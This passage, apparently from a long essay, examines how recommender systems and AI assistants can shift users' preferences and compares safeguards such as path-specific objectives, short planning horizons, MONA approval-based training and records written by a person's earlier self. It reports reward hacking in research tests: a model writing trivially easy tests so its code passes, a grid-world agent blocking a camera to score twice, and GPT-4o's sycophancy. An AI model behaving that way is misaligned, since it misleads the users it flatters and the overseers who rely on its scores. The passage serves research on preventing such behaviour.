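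Unfortunately, the match also taught her how to fight with a mace. Everyone in the data who has learned this also overrates the mace, so the system can predict purchases equally well from the skill or from the opinion. If it has learned to rely on the skill, resetting the opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps sending in opponents with maces. A feed could fail the same way if it predicted Maria's clicks from her familiarity with the celebrities, which grows along with her interest in them.

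A commenter on the post notes that one person's past clicks are rarely enough to model that person's original opinions, so real recommenders pool data from many users. This makes it harder to distinguish the opinions people started with from those they acquired from the system. Learning from only the first post each user sees would keep the two separate but discard most of the data.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether these diagrams are reliable. On one plausible reading of the frozen-model design, the recommender still adapts its behaviour when people change how they respond to its influence, as we would expect of a system that was steering them. The paper concludes that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything other than the system's decisions do not depend on one another. A preference model learned from people's behaviour seems to fail this condition,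 because its rule depends on how people respond. Designers therefore have to check how they built the replacement model, in addition to deleting an arrow from the diagram.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who clicked on its recommendations came back more often. Training periodically replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that had made their users predictable. The researchers changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it from users' default preferences instead of their actual ones.

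Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three default courses slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the trusted policy marginally ahead. Accuracy hardly suffered, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, which was intended, because the researchers considered it fair to win people's loyalty through good service. (Moving recommenders between groups of users, a rival method, slowed drift at first but led to more of it later.)

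Preferences still drifted under all three, and even under completely random recommendations, because these simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it showed users the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore did not remove the drift caused by exposure itself.

The method is safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under rough or careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people can think for themselves while being pulled in many directions. The short YouTube experiments described earlier give that some support. But Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case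 in which the content a user finds most interesting would radicalise them. A recommender that recommended what interested them would then radicalise them without having any incentive to do so.

Derek's assistant is another such case. It makes him a poet because his starting preferences favour becoming one, and it has no incentive to cause or avoid his later unhappiness.

Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree, to be judged from evidence. Carey calls stability an open question for a range of proposed uses, including recommenders. The theory has advanced more than the testing. Carey's thesis defines an "impact incentive" as a system's tendency to influence something, whether to gain reward or as a side effect. Designers can use this concept to look for influence that the usual test would miss. *MONA* (2025) applies the control-incentive test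 to a short-horizon training method and proves that the method removes control incentives over later states. No trial of a path-specific objective with real users appears to have been published.

### Whether the condition could hold in a personal world

Removing the incentive would still be useful in a personal world. A system that earns more reward by steering its occupant's preferences will tend to find which kinds of pressure work on her, and it has decades to do so. With the incentive removed, training no longer favours policies because they change her into someone whose preferences earn the system more reward.

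The stability condition, however, would probably fail. Farquhar and colleagues expect political beliefs to be stable partly because people already live among competing influences. In a personal world, one system supplies nearly all the influences, and if they lean the same way, little counteracts them. Small side effects can also add up over decades, whether or not the system gains from them.

The default course is also hard to set here, for the same reasons as the baseline for a drift penalty. Recording the occupant's preferences again before each decision avoids having to forecast them over a lifetime, but the system will then serve any preferences that have shifted by accident.

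Designers would also have to decide what counts as delicate. The recommender test left loyalty out, which is reasonable when loyalty means returning to a website. In a personal world, loyalty could mean that the occupant prefers her artificial friends to everyone else and no longer wants to leave. The system would keep its incentive to cultivate that attachment unless the designers counted it as delicate. But if they included it along with her beliefs, tastes and habits, they would have to predict how a largely imaginary version of her would respond to almost everything the system did.

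Even a perfect version would not protect the occupant who lost interest in her sister because her artificial friends were better company. If her first-day preferences include warm and funny company, the system scores well by providing such friends, even without a control incentive over her feelings about her sister. To prevent this, the designers would have to reward the system for keeping the sisters close, which means deciding that her attachment to her sister is worth keeping.

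## Short planning horizons and approval-based objectives

A path-specific objective depends on predicting how someone would respond if the system had never influenced her. A shorter planning horizon avoids the need for that prediction. A myopic feed is trained only on the next click, so if Maria has a 40% chance of clicking on the varied mix and a 20% chance of clicking on a celebrity scandal, it shows her the mix. Hooking her on scandals would bring more clicks later, but training does not credit those clicks to the scandals that hooked her. The feed therefore has no incentive to hook her, even if it can predict exactly how to do so.

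### What changes as the horizon grows

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons make adaptive systems safer. Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the disagreement to three separate effects of horizon length: which kinds of influence are possible, whether they raise the system's score, and whether that score reflects their later negative effects.

If it takes at least three scandals to hook Maria, a feed that trains on two articles at a time is never rewarded for hooking her. A longer horizon lets the system use slower kinds of influence as well as the quick ones.

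Influence also has to pay for itself. Suppose that changing a person takes k steps and costs the system a total reward of c along the way, after which it earns an extra g at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, the change pays if

g(H − k) > c

In Maria's case, k is 3, c is 0.6 clicks and g is 0.4, which gives the five-article threshold from the original example.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person would yield a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximises real-time reward will change her once its horizon is long enough. An initial loss of reward can delay this but not prevent it, because the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds the loss.

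These two effects favour short horizons, but some harmful influence pays immediately and costs the system later. A short horizon then hides the cost.

### Clickbait and YouTube

Suppose Maria trusts her feed and clicks on 60% of exaggerated headlines and 40% of honest ones. After a single exaggerated headline she loses that trust, and from then on she clicks on 30% of exaggerated headlines and 20% of honest ones. A myopic feed always picks the exaggerated headline, because it gets more clicks whether or not she trusts the feed. Over ten articles, the feed gets 3.3 clicks on average, while honest headlines would have gotten 4.

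A horizon of two articles is enough to fix this. An honest headline followed by an exaggerated one gets 1.0 clicks, while two exaggerated ones get 0.9. A feed that plans two articles ahead, and replans before each one, therefore keeps choosing honest headlines. In this example, the longer horizon is better for both Maria and the feed.

YouTube's experience partly fits this story. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube said that its recommendations had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people kept watching. When it switched to favouring videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on the videos that followed, people clicked less but watched more. The later *On YouTube's recommendation system* puts the immediate drop in views at 20%. It also reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months,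 which suggests that recommending those videos had reduced later viewing.

The 2012 change altered both what the system counted and how far ahead it counted, so it can't show the effect of the longer horizon alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a cleaner test. YouTube's existing system scored each video partly by how long it expected the user to engage with it. The researchers kept the same inputs and network design but replaced that estimate with a longer-term one, which added the predicted value of the user's next visit to the homepage and, through it, of later visits. Over three weeks of live traffic, users of the long-horizon version had consistently longer sessions.

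Engagement could rise because people came across fewer disappointing videos or because the system gave them tastes that kept them watching. Ie and colleagues did not measure what users wanted, so their test cannot separate these explanations.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It describes Reinforce, another long-horizon system at YouTube, which Google's researchers hoped would keep people engaged by expanding their tastes. One of them, Minmin Chen, told a conference that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%, and that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman disputed her claim that Reinforce was the site's most successful launch in two years. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos.

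Leading people to a different state could mean introducing a bored viewer to jazz, which many would welcome. But a system with a longer planning horizon is rewarded for any shift that increases viewing, whether or not the viewer would have agreed to it. YouTube came to doubt that all watch time was worth having and began asking viewers to rate videos. It now counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars, and it uses a model to predict ratings for viewers who don't answer.

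In September 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported an interview with Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube. He described the aim of its recommendation system as long-term value to users, judged by whether they return and feel that the site delivered. The interview included no data on how well this works. Someone might return because the recommendations are good or because they have formed a habit they would rather not have.

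### How selection can undo a short horizon

Designers who choose a short horizon must also ensure that the rest of the training process preserves it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a horizon of one step would stay short-sighted when an outer training loop selected among them.

In one test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, choosing at every step to cooperate or defect. Defecting always raised its reward at that step by 0.5 but lowered its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defected averaged −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperated averaged 0. The researchers counted cooperation as a failure because it represented investing in future reward, which a myopic learner should not do.

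When trained individually with a standard method, the learners nearly always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so this process copied them. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though each learner's training still counted only the next reward.

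Judging the learners on a single step did not reliably prevent this. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it enters the current step in a better position. Similarly, if a company compares several myopic feeds by today's clicks, the winner may be the one that happened to get its readers hooked over the past month.

Some learners failed the test even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which learned to polarise partisan users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation looked more rewarding than it was.

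As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that invests in the future then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer outperforms its rivals. This cut cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and very frequent selection.

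The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Even among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way shifted their users more once accuracy passed 60%, so better predictions don't fully explain the difference. The remedy also failed in the later simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

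These were toy environments, and the researchers built the drift into the recommender simulation. The mechanism matters in practice because companies also run outer loops by hand. Beaupré said that YouTube runs hundreds of experiments at any time and would not have released its redesigned desktop homepage if the change had reduced viewing. Suppose a team gives ten versions of a myopic feed to different users for three months and keeps the version with the most viewing. If one version has made its users keener to watch, the team will tend to choose it, even if nobody intended to reward that effect. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to check how the team chooses between versions, as well as what each version maximises.

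### Rewarding what an overseer approves of

A purely myopic system is also of limited use. For example, a myopic tutor would skip dull exercises that would help the student next month. Approval-based objectives are meant to restore foresight without rewarding the system for how the future turns out. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. Such an agent does not try to maximise its future ratings.

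Suppose an assistant can send its overseer a flattering reply or an honest one. The flattering reply would cheer him up, which would raise every rating he gives by 0.2. But in any given mood, he rates the honest reply 0.1 higher than the flattering one. If the assistant compares his ratings of the two replies in the same mood, it sends the honest one, because cheering him up does not change which reply he prefers.

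An approval-based objective works only if the action cannot affect its own rating. Suppose a user in a neutral mood would rate flattery 0.5 and honesty 0.6. If he rates only the reply he has just read, flattery gets 0.7 because it has already improved his mood, while honesty still gets 0.6. Training on those ratings produces flattery.

*MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, turns a similar idea into a training method and tests it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let r be the reward for taking action a in situation s. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

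r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

The sum covers every later step j, and γ, at most 1, can give distant rewards less weight. MONA removes the sum and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worth taking. If an editor oversaw Maria's feed, the feed would gain from hooking her only if the editor thought showing her scandals was a good idea.

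The overseer must judge each action before seeing its results. An editor who watched Maria for a month and then approved whatever had brought in clicks would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. As a middle option, the overseer could consult forecasters with better foresight, such as a research team or a prediction market. But they may predict the system's reward well without considering whether the plan is good, so an editor who relied on traders to forecast clicks would end up approving the scandals.

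### The test-writing experiment

One experiment in the paper resembles a feed that shapes the tastes people later use to judge it. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it could make the coding easier by writing tests that were easy to pass.

Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code then received a score from 0 to 1 for passing the tests. The model being trained was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to behave like a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement during training.

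Under ordinary training, the code score also counted towards the test-writing step. The model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every test has the same answer, so code that always returned that answer would pass them all. The model's measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests that were not used in training.

With MONA, the test-writing step received only the score for the tests themselves. The model's measured score was lower, but its code did better on the thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and gave both the same scores for each step, so MONA had no extra help in detecting the trick. Models trained with MONA also discovered easy tests during training but did not keep writing them, because easy tests earned nothing extra at the step where the model wrote them.

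The result is encouraging for preventing preference drift, where a system also gains at one step by lowering the standard it will face at another. But the experiment had only two steps, and nobody's preferences could change.

### What the method leaves out

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. A chatbot can still win approval with one reply that tells the rater what they want to hear, and *MONA* gives such flattery as an example of what the method cannot fix. The model also still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and another way to catch bad individual steps.

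The restriction can also rule out good actions whose purpose the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of it would not have approved it. The researchers meant MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

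In a further test, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could score twice by blocking the camera first. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Designers with a poor overseer may therefore have to choose between a system that achieves little and one that could cheat.

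*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines imperfect overseers in the same grid world. In the original neural-network results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which scored actions by how likely they were to lead to proper work rather than cheating. In the best run, the agent again never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

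This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. More training might produce a competent agent or a cheating one. Heath suggests content recommendation as a future use and says the main difficulty is building an approval signal that captures what is valuable to users rather than what engages them. No follow-up appears to have tested MONA on people whose preferences could change.

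### When users' approval misled training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users gave these ratings after reading a reply, so a reply that pleased them could raise its own score, as in the example of the cheerful overseer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

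Ratings may not have been the only cause. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

The company's checks had the same weakness as its reward because both relied partly on user approval. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. Users in trial comparisons liked the new version, and those results persuaded the company to release it.

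OpenAI's first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On that account, the case resembles clickbait, whose harm a longer view would have revealed. People tire of empty praise, and many complained within days. But rewarding long-term satisfaction could have produced something like Alice's assistant, which soothes her until she is content to eat badly. The episode shows that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what people want from a system, but not that the update changed anyone's lasting preferences, since it was live for only a few days and OpenAI's account concerns the model's behaviour.

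### Horizons and approval in a personal world

Planning over a long horizon loses much of its advantage in a personal world. A feed that plans far ahead has reason to avoid clickbait, because disappointed readers click less or leave. The occupant of a personal world has little else to turn to, so a system could wear down her trust without losing her attention. If she never leaves, its operator can't learn anything from whether she returns.

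A longer horizon also increases the danger. If changing the occupant gains the system an extra 0.001 points a day, the total over forty years, or about 14,600 days, is 14.6 points, which outweighs an initial loss of 14. A system with a horizon that long could gain from shifts far too small for anyone to notice day to day.

A short planning horizon removes the incentive to change an occupant's preferences for later reward, but many good things in life take years to show their value. A system scored one day at a time would have no reason to introduce the occupant to a difficult neighbour who might become a close friend, or to let her struggle through her first year of the cello. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) could allow both if an overseer approved of them in advance. The short horizon would also have to apply at every level, including the choice between versions of the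 system, so operators could not keep whichever version produced the happiest reports.

The overseer's foresight would then limit the method. Suppose each evening with her artificial friends reduces the occupant's closeness to her sister by 0.01%. An overseer who considers one evening at a time would reasonably approve each one. After twenty years of such evenings, the occupant would have lost about half of that closeness. To prevent this, the overseer would have to judge each evening as part of a pattern lasting decades and predict how that pattern would affect one particular woman. The short studies described earlier offer little help with such predictions.

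Letting the occupant approve the system's actions would respect her authority over her own life, and she knows things about her life that an outside reviewer would not. But the system is changing the person giving approval. Even if she rates every option in advance and in the same mood, so that the system gains nothing by flattering her, her ratings will change as her preferences drift. At first she might approve of one evening a week with her artificial friends. Once she has grown fonder of them, she approves of three, and the extra evenings make her fonder still. The system does what she approves of at each stage, although she might have refused the result on her first day.

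Selection between worlds would add an incentive for this drift. Suppose one design improves its occupants' lives and raises their ratings by 0.1, while another makes its occupants easier to please and raises their ratings by 0.2. If the operator builds new worlds by copying the design with the highest ratings, the second one spreads, even if neither system plans ahead. Operators could reduce this risk by choosing designs by something other than the ratings of people who have lived under them, but they would then need another standard for what makes a world good for its occupant.

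## Oversight by a person's earlier self

If an occupant's approval drifts along with her preferences, a designer could instead consult what she wrote before the system influenced her. Her earlier self knew her life better than an outside reviewer could, and the system's later influence cannot change what she wrote. Alice set up a simple version of this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. Carroll and colleagues point out that when she later asks for some, it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her original wish or respect her present choice.

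An objective that serves starting preferences uses them to score everything the system does. Under this safeguard, earlier preferences only check particular changes. The procedure could have four steps:

1. The occupant records her preferences, and how strongly she holds them, before she moves in and once a year afterwards. She also records her meta-preferences: which preferences she would like to keep, lose or acquire, and which kinds of influence she accepts.
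2. She lists the changes that need her earlier consent. She might protect her closeness to her sister and her political beliefs, but not her taste in music.
3. Before the system does anything that its user model expects to shift a protected preference, it checks the expected shift against the records. Each new yearly record goes through the same check, in case the model missed something. If the records forbid the change, the system must drop the plan. If they do not cover it, the system asks her.
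4. Each record expires after a set number of years unless she renews it. She can appeal against any restriction to someone independent of the system.

### What the records need to contain

A list of likes and dislikes would not be enough. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that knowing what caused a shift in preference can't show whether the person welcomed it. They criticise both drift penalties and path-specific objectives on this ground. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually won him over would help him, and a safeguard that blocked the shift would leave him with a preference he does not want. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, without wanting to lose that enjoyment in future.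 The records therefore have to cover what a person would like to want later, as well as how she feels about her wants today.

Designers also have to ask how strongly a person holds a meta-preference, meaning a preference about her own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, if someone loves detective novels and faintly wishes she read more philosophy, that wish is not a request to take the novels away. The circumstances in which preferences are recorded also matter. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, so a designer who collects every record in a calm interview favours one side of the person.

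Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system ask for a user's consent before showing her anything likely to change her preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They concede that a system could evade this safeguard by first changing her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about what to prefer, and then obtaining her consent to everything else. Like the economist David George, they expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable, but they leave open how easily a system could shift them. Dated records would at least show what her meta-preferences were before she began using the system.

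### Limits people set on their own phones

The best evidence that people want to restrain their later selves comes from a study of smartphone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits on individual apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants could not raise it when they reached it. They had no financial incentive to set limits, yet 89% set some that would have reduced their usual screen time, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. On average, they valued three more weeks of access to the limit-setting tool at $4.20.

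The limits would have cut screen time by 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them. Use of the six apps the study focused on, which included Facebook and YouTube, fell by only 22 minutes, or 16%, mainly because participants snoozed their limits. Participants spent about half of the time they saved on other apps, where they had been less likely to set limits. A list of protected preferences could fail in the same way, because any preference the occupant forgot to protect could keep drifting.

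In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to use the six apps less for three weeks. Three to six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Participants had correctly predicted that the change would last, but when they learned of the payments three weeks ahead, they did little to cut down in preparation. People can apparently know that what they do today will change what they want next month and still ignore it when they choose, which is a reason to ask them in advance.

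Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, cautions that the tool alone would probably have had less effect, because surveys had guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal use. Access to the limits did not detectably improve overall well-being. The experiment also concerned temptation from one day to the next, so it does not show whether people would accept restrictions they had set ten years earlier, after their idea of a good life had changed.

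### Directives written before a crisis

Psychiatric advance directives cover longer periods. In these documents, people with a mental illness state while they are well how they want others to treat them if a crisis impairs their judgement. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 394 French adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had entered hospital involuntarily within the previous year. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of those receiving usual care. The share admitted at all, voluntarily or not, did not differ significantly.

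The directives may not explain the whole effect. Of the 196 people offered help, 107 completed a directive, 29 used one in a crisis, and 22 had their directive followed. Yet 26 fewer people in this group had a compulsory admission than in the other group, which was about the same size. Some of the benefit may have come from discussing warning signs with a peer worker, but the trial could not separate the effect of that conversation from the effect of the directive.

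A self-binding directive goes further, instructing doctors to overrule the person's refusal of treatment in a future crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 565 people in the UK who reported a bipolar diagnosis. Of these, 82% favoured such directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking, while 40% of opponents considered their thinking valid when they were unwell. Only about 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

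Dutch law gives these directives legal force and offers a model for expiry and appeal. As Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, someone must assess the person's mental capacity when she writes the directive. The directive must state when it takes effect, what care she requests, how long involuntary treatment may last and how long the directive remains valid. A judge must authorise the treatment after a review by an independent psychiatrist. To revoke the directive, the person must meet the same conditions as when she made it, so she can't simply revoke it during a manic episode.

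These protections are slow. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that authorisation can take more than four weeks. In another study with the same main title, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people with experience of the Dutch system and report very low uptake and limited updating of the documents. A personal world could make recording easier, but a yearly form can also become routine and go unread.

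Scholten and colleagues found that patients and professionals worried about outdated content, unclear wording and pressure from relatives. They seldom raised the objection, common among ethicists, that a past self has no right to bind a different present self. That may be because a psychiatric crisis usually ends, after which the person can say whether the directive served her well. An occupant who has drifted for ten years may never return to her earlier outlook, and she would probably have full mental capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely legally competent, which makes them hard to justify as a substitute for lost judgement. This objection is stronger in the occupant's case because she isn't ill.

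### Ranking by what people say they want

Recommenders can also follow people's considered wishes instead of their clicks. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets overall, and its political choices 0.18 lower, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer.

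The researchers then simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A person's considered preferences can therefore be as narrow as her impulsive ones. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side.

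Nobody used the new timeline, and it drew on only about twenty tweets per person. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. Milli and colleagues also cite a Facebook study with a different result, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to members of their own racial or religious group. A newer method, published in 2024, is designed to infer considered preferences from whether users return to a platform, although people may also return out of habit. All these methods measure what people want now. If a user's preferences had already drifted, the methods would produce rankings that suited the changed preferences, so a record of the user's earlier preferences might add information they miss.

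### The dispute over which self has authority

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist who intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. If he changes his mind, his wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that the young man no longer exists.

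The best case for the young nobleman is that people need to be able to commit themselves. Someone who can bind her future self can make promises and begin projects that take decades. If changing her mind always cancelled her commitments, anyone able to change her mind could cancel them, including a system that would gain by doing so. The nobleman also chose his ideals before he had a fortune to lose by keeping them.

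The later self can reply that he is the one who has to live with the result, and that he may have learned something. Perhaps he has spent years among the peasants and found that his plan would leave them in debt. The young man had only imagined middle age. He also knew that his older self would object, and he dismissed the objection as corruption without hearing the reasons.

Dementia raises a similar question about real patients. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, enjoying peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painting much the same picture again and again. He argued that if Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia, doctors should respect it. Her interest in pleasant experiences mattered, but she also had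 what he called critical interests, which concern whether a life as a whole goes the way the person thinks it should. Since Margo could no longer judge how her life as a whole should go, he thought her earlier judgement still applied.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them. People who sign such documents do not know what dementia will be like for them, and some who dreaded it may turn out to be content. Many people also do not think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end. On this view, letting a happy woman die of a treatable illness for the sake of values she no longer has would sacrifice her interests to a document.

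Dworkin's argument gives an occupant's earlier self less authority than it may seem to, because it depends on Margo having lost the ability to judge her life as a whole. If she had kept that ability and changed her mind, her new decision would have replaced the old one. The occupant still has that ability, so her earlier self needs another claim to authority. The best one is that the system helped produce her new view, perhaps by means she had said she would not accept. The nobleman's wife could apply a similar test. She might release her husband if he had changed his mind after studying land reform, but refuse if flatterers had spent years persuading him.

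### Ten yearly records

Suppose an occupant has made ten yearly records. After the fourth, she begins to feel less close to her sister because her artificial friends are such good company. The system now proposes replacing her sister's weekly visits with monthly ones. This change is unacceptable by the standards of the first four records but fine by those of the other six.

If each record counts as one vote, the change passes by six to four, because drift has already shaped the six records in the majority. When drift starts after record k, the shifted records form a majority once there are more than 2k records. Here k is 4, so this happens with the ninth record. Requiring a four-fifths majority would only delay the change until the twentieth record, when it would pass by sixteen to four.

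Vetoing any departure from the first record of the occupant's preferences permanently blocks the change, but it is another case of lock-in because it also blocks welcome growth. If she arrived thinking classical music was pompous, the veto would have ruled out the cello lessons she came to love.

Giving older records more weight does not solve the problem. If each record counts 80% as much as the one before it, the first four hold about 66% of the weight after ten years and never less than 59%, so later records could never outvote them. If each counts 90% as much, the first four lose their majority with the twelfth record. A voting rule detects only that the answers changed, so it would treat a lesson learned from life the same as an effect of the system.

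Meta-preferences work better in this example. If the first record protects her closeness to her sister and welcomes new skills, it blocks the change to the visits and permits the cello without a vote. For changes that it doesn't cover, the records could still alert a reviewer to drift. The difference between the fourth and fifth records suggests when the drift began, so the reviewer would know which year's events to examine. Real answers vary from year to year, and a slow drift might leave no obvious break, so the records would often narrow the search only to a period of several years.

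### An earlier self in a personal world

When an occupant writes her first record, she knows only the outside world. She can protect her family ties and her politics, but may not think of a rule about a companion modelled on her dead father, or about a village whose inhabitants all find her fascinating. She could write a broader rule, such as "do nothing that makes me care less about real people", but somebody would have to interpret it.

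If the system interprets the record, it can follow the wording but defeat the purpose. If asked to keep the sisters in touch, it could schedule their calls for times when both are tired, or offer a simulated sister who is easier to talk to. Patients and professionals already report disputes over the wording of psychiatric directives, even though nobody in those settings controls the patient's whole environment. The occupant's records therefore need an outside interpreter. She may also need independent help writing them, since a company that sells personal worlds would have an interest in her protecting few changes.

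Another difficulty is how long consent should last. A phone limit binds someone for a day, and a Dutch self-binding directive applies to a particular kind of crisis during a stated period. Consent that an occupant gives at thirty could still bind her at seventy. If her records expire after five years unless she renews them, she may already have drifted by the time she decides whether to renew. If they never expire, she can't escape a mistake she made on entry. Requiring her to make the same request several times over a year before her records are changed would filter out passing moods but not drift.

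To appeal, a person must also know that the records exist. In Yampolskiy's proposal, occupants would probably forget that they live in a simulation, so an occupant could face restrictions for forty years without knowing that she had written them.

Designers could reduce these problems by having the records bind the system instead of the occupant. A record might forbid the system to schedule artificial company during her sister's visits, or to suggest fewer visits, while leaving her free to cancel them herself. Her earlier self would then control some of the influences on her, but not what she does. This would be easier to justify than forcing her to keep seeing someone she no longer wants to see. It would also protect her less, because the system would still shape the rest of her week and could make her more likely to cancel. Even then, the first record should not be able to waive her right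 to leave, because leaving may be her only way to escape a rule that turns out badly.

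## Oversight by trusted people and outside reviewers

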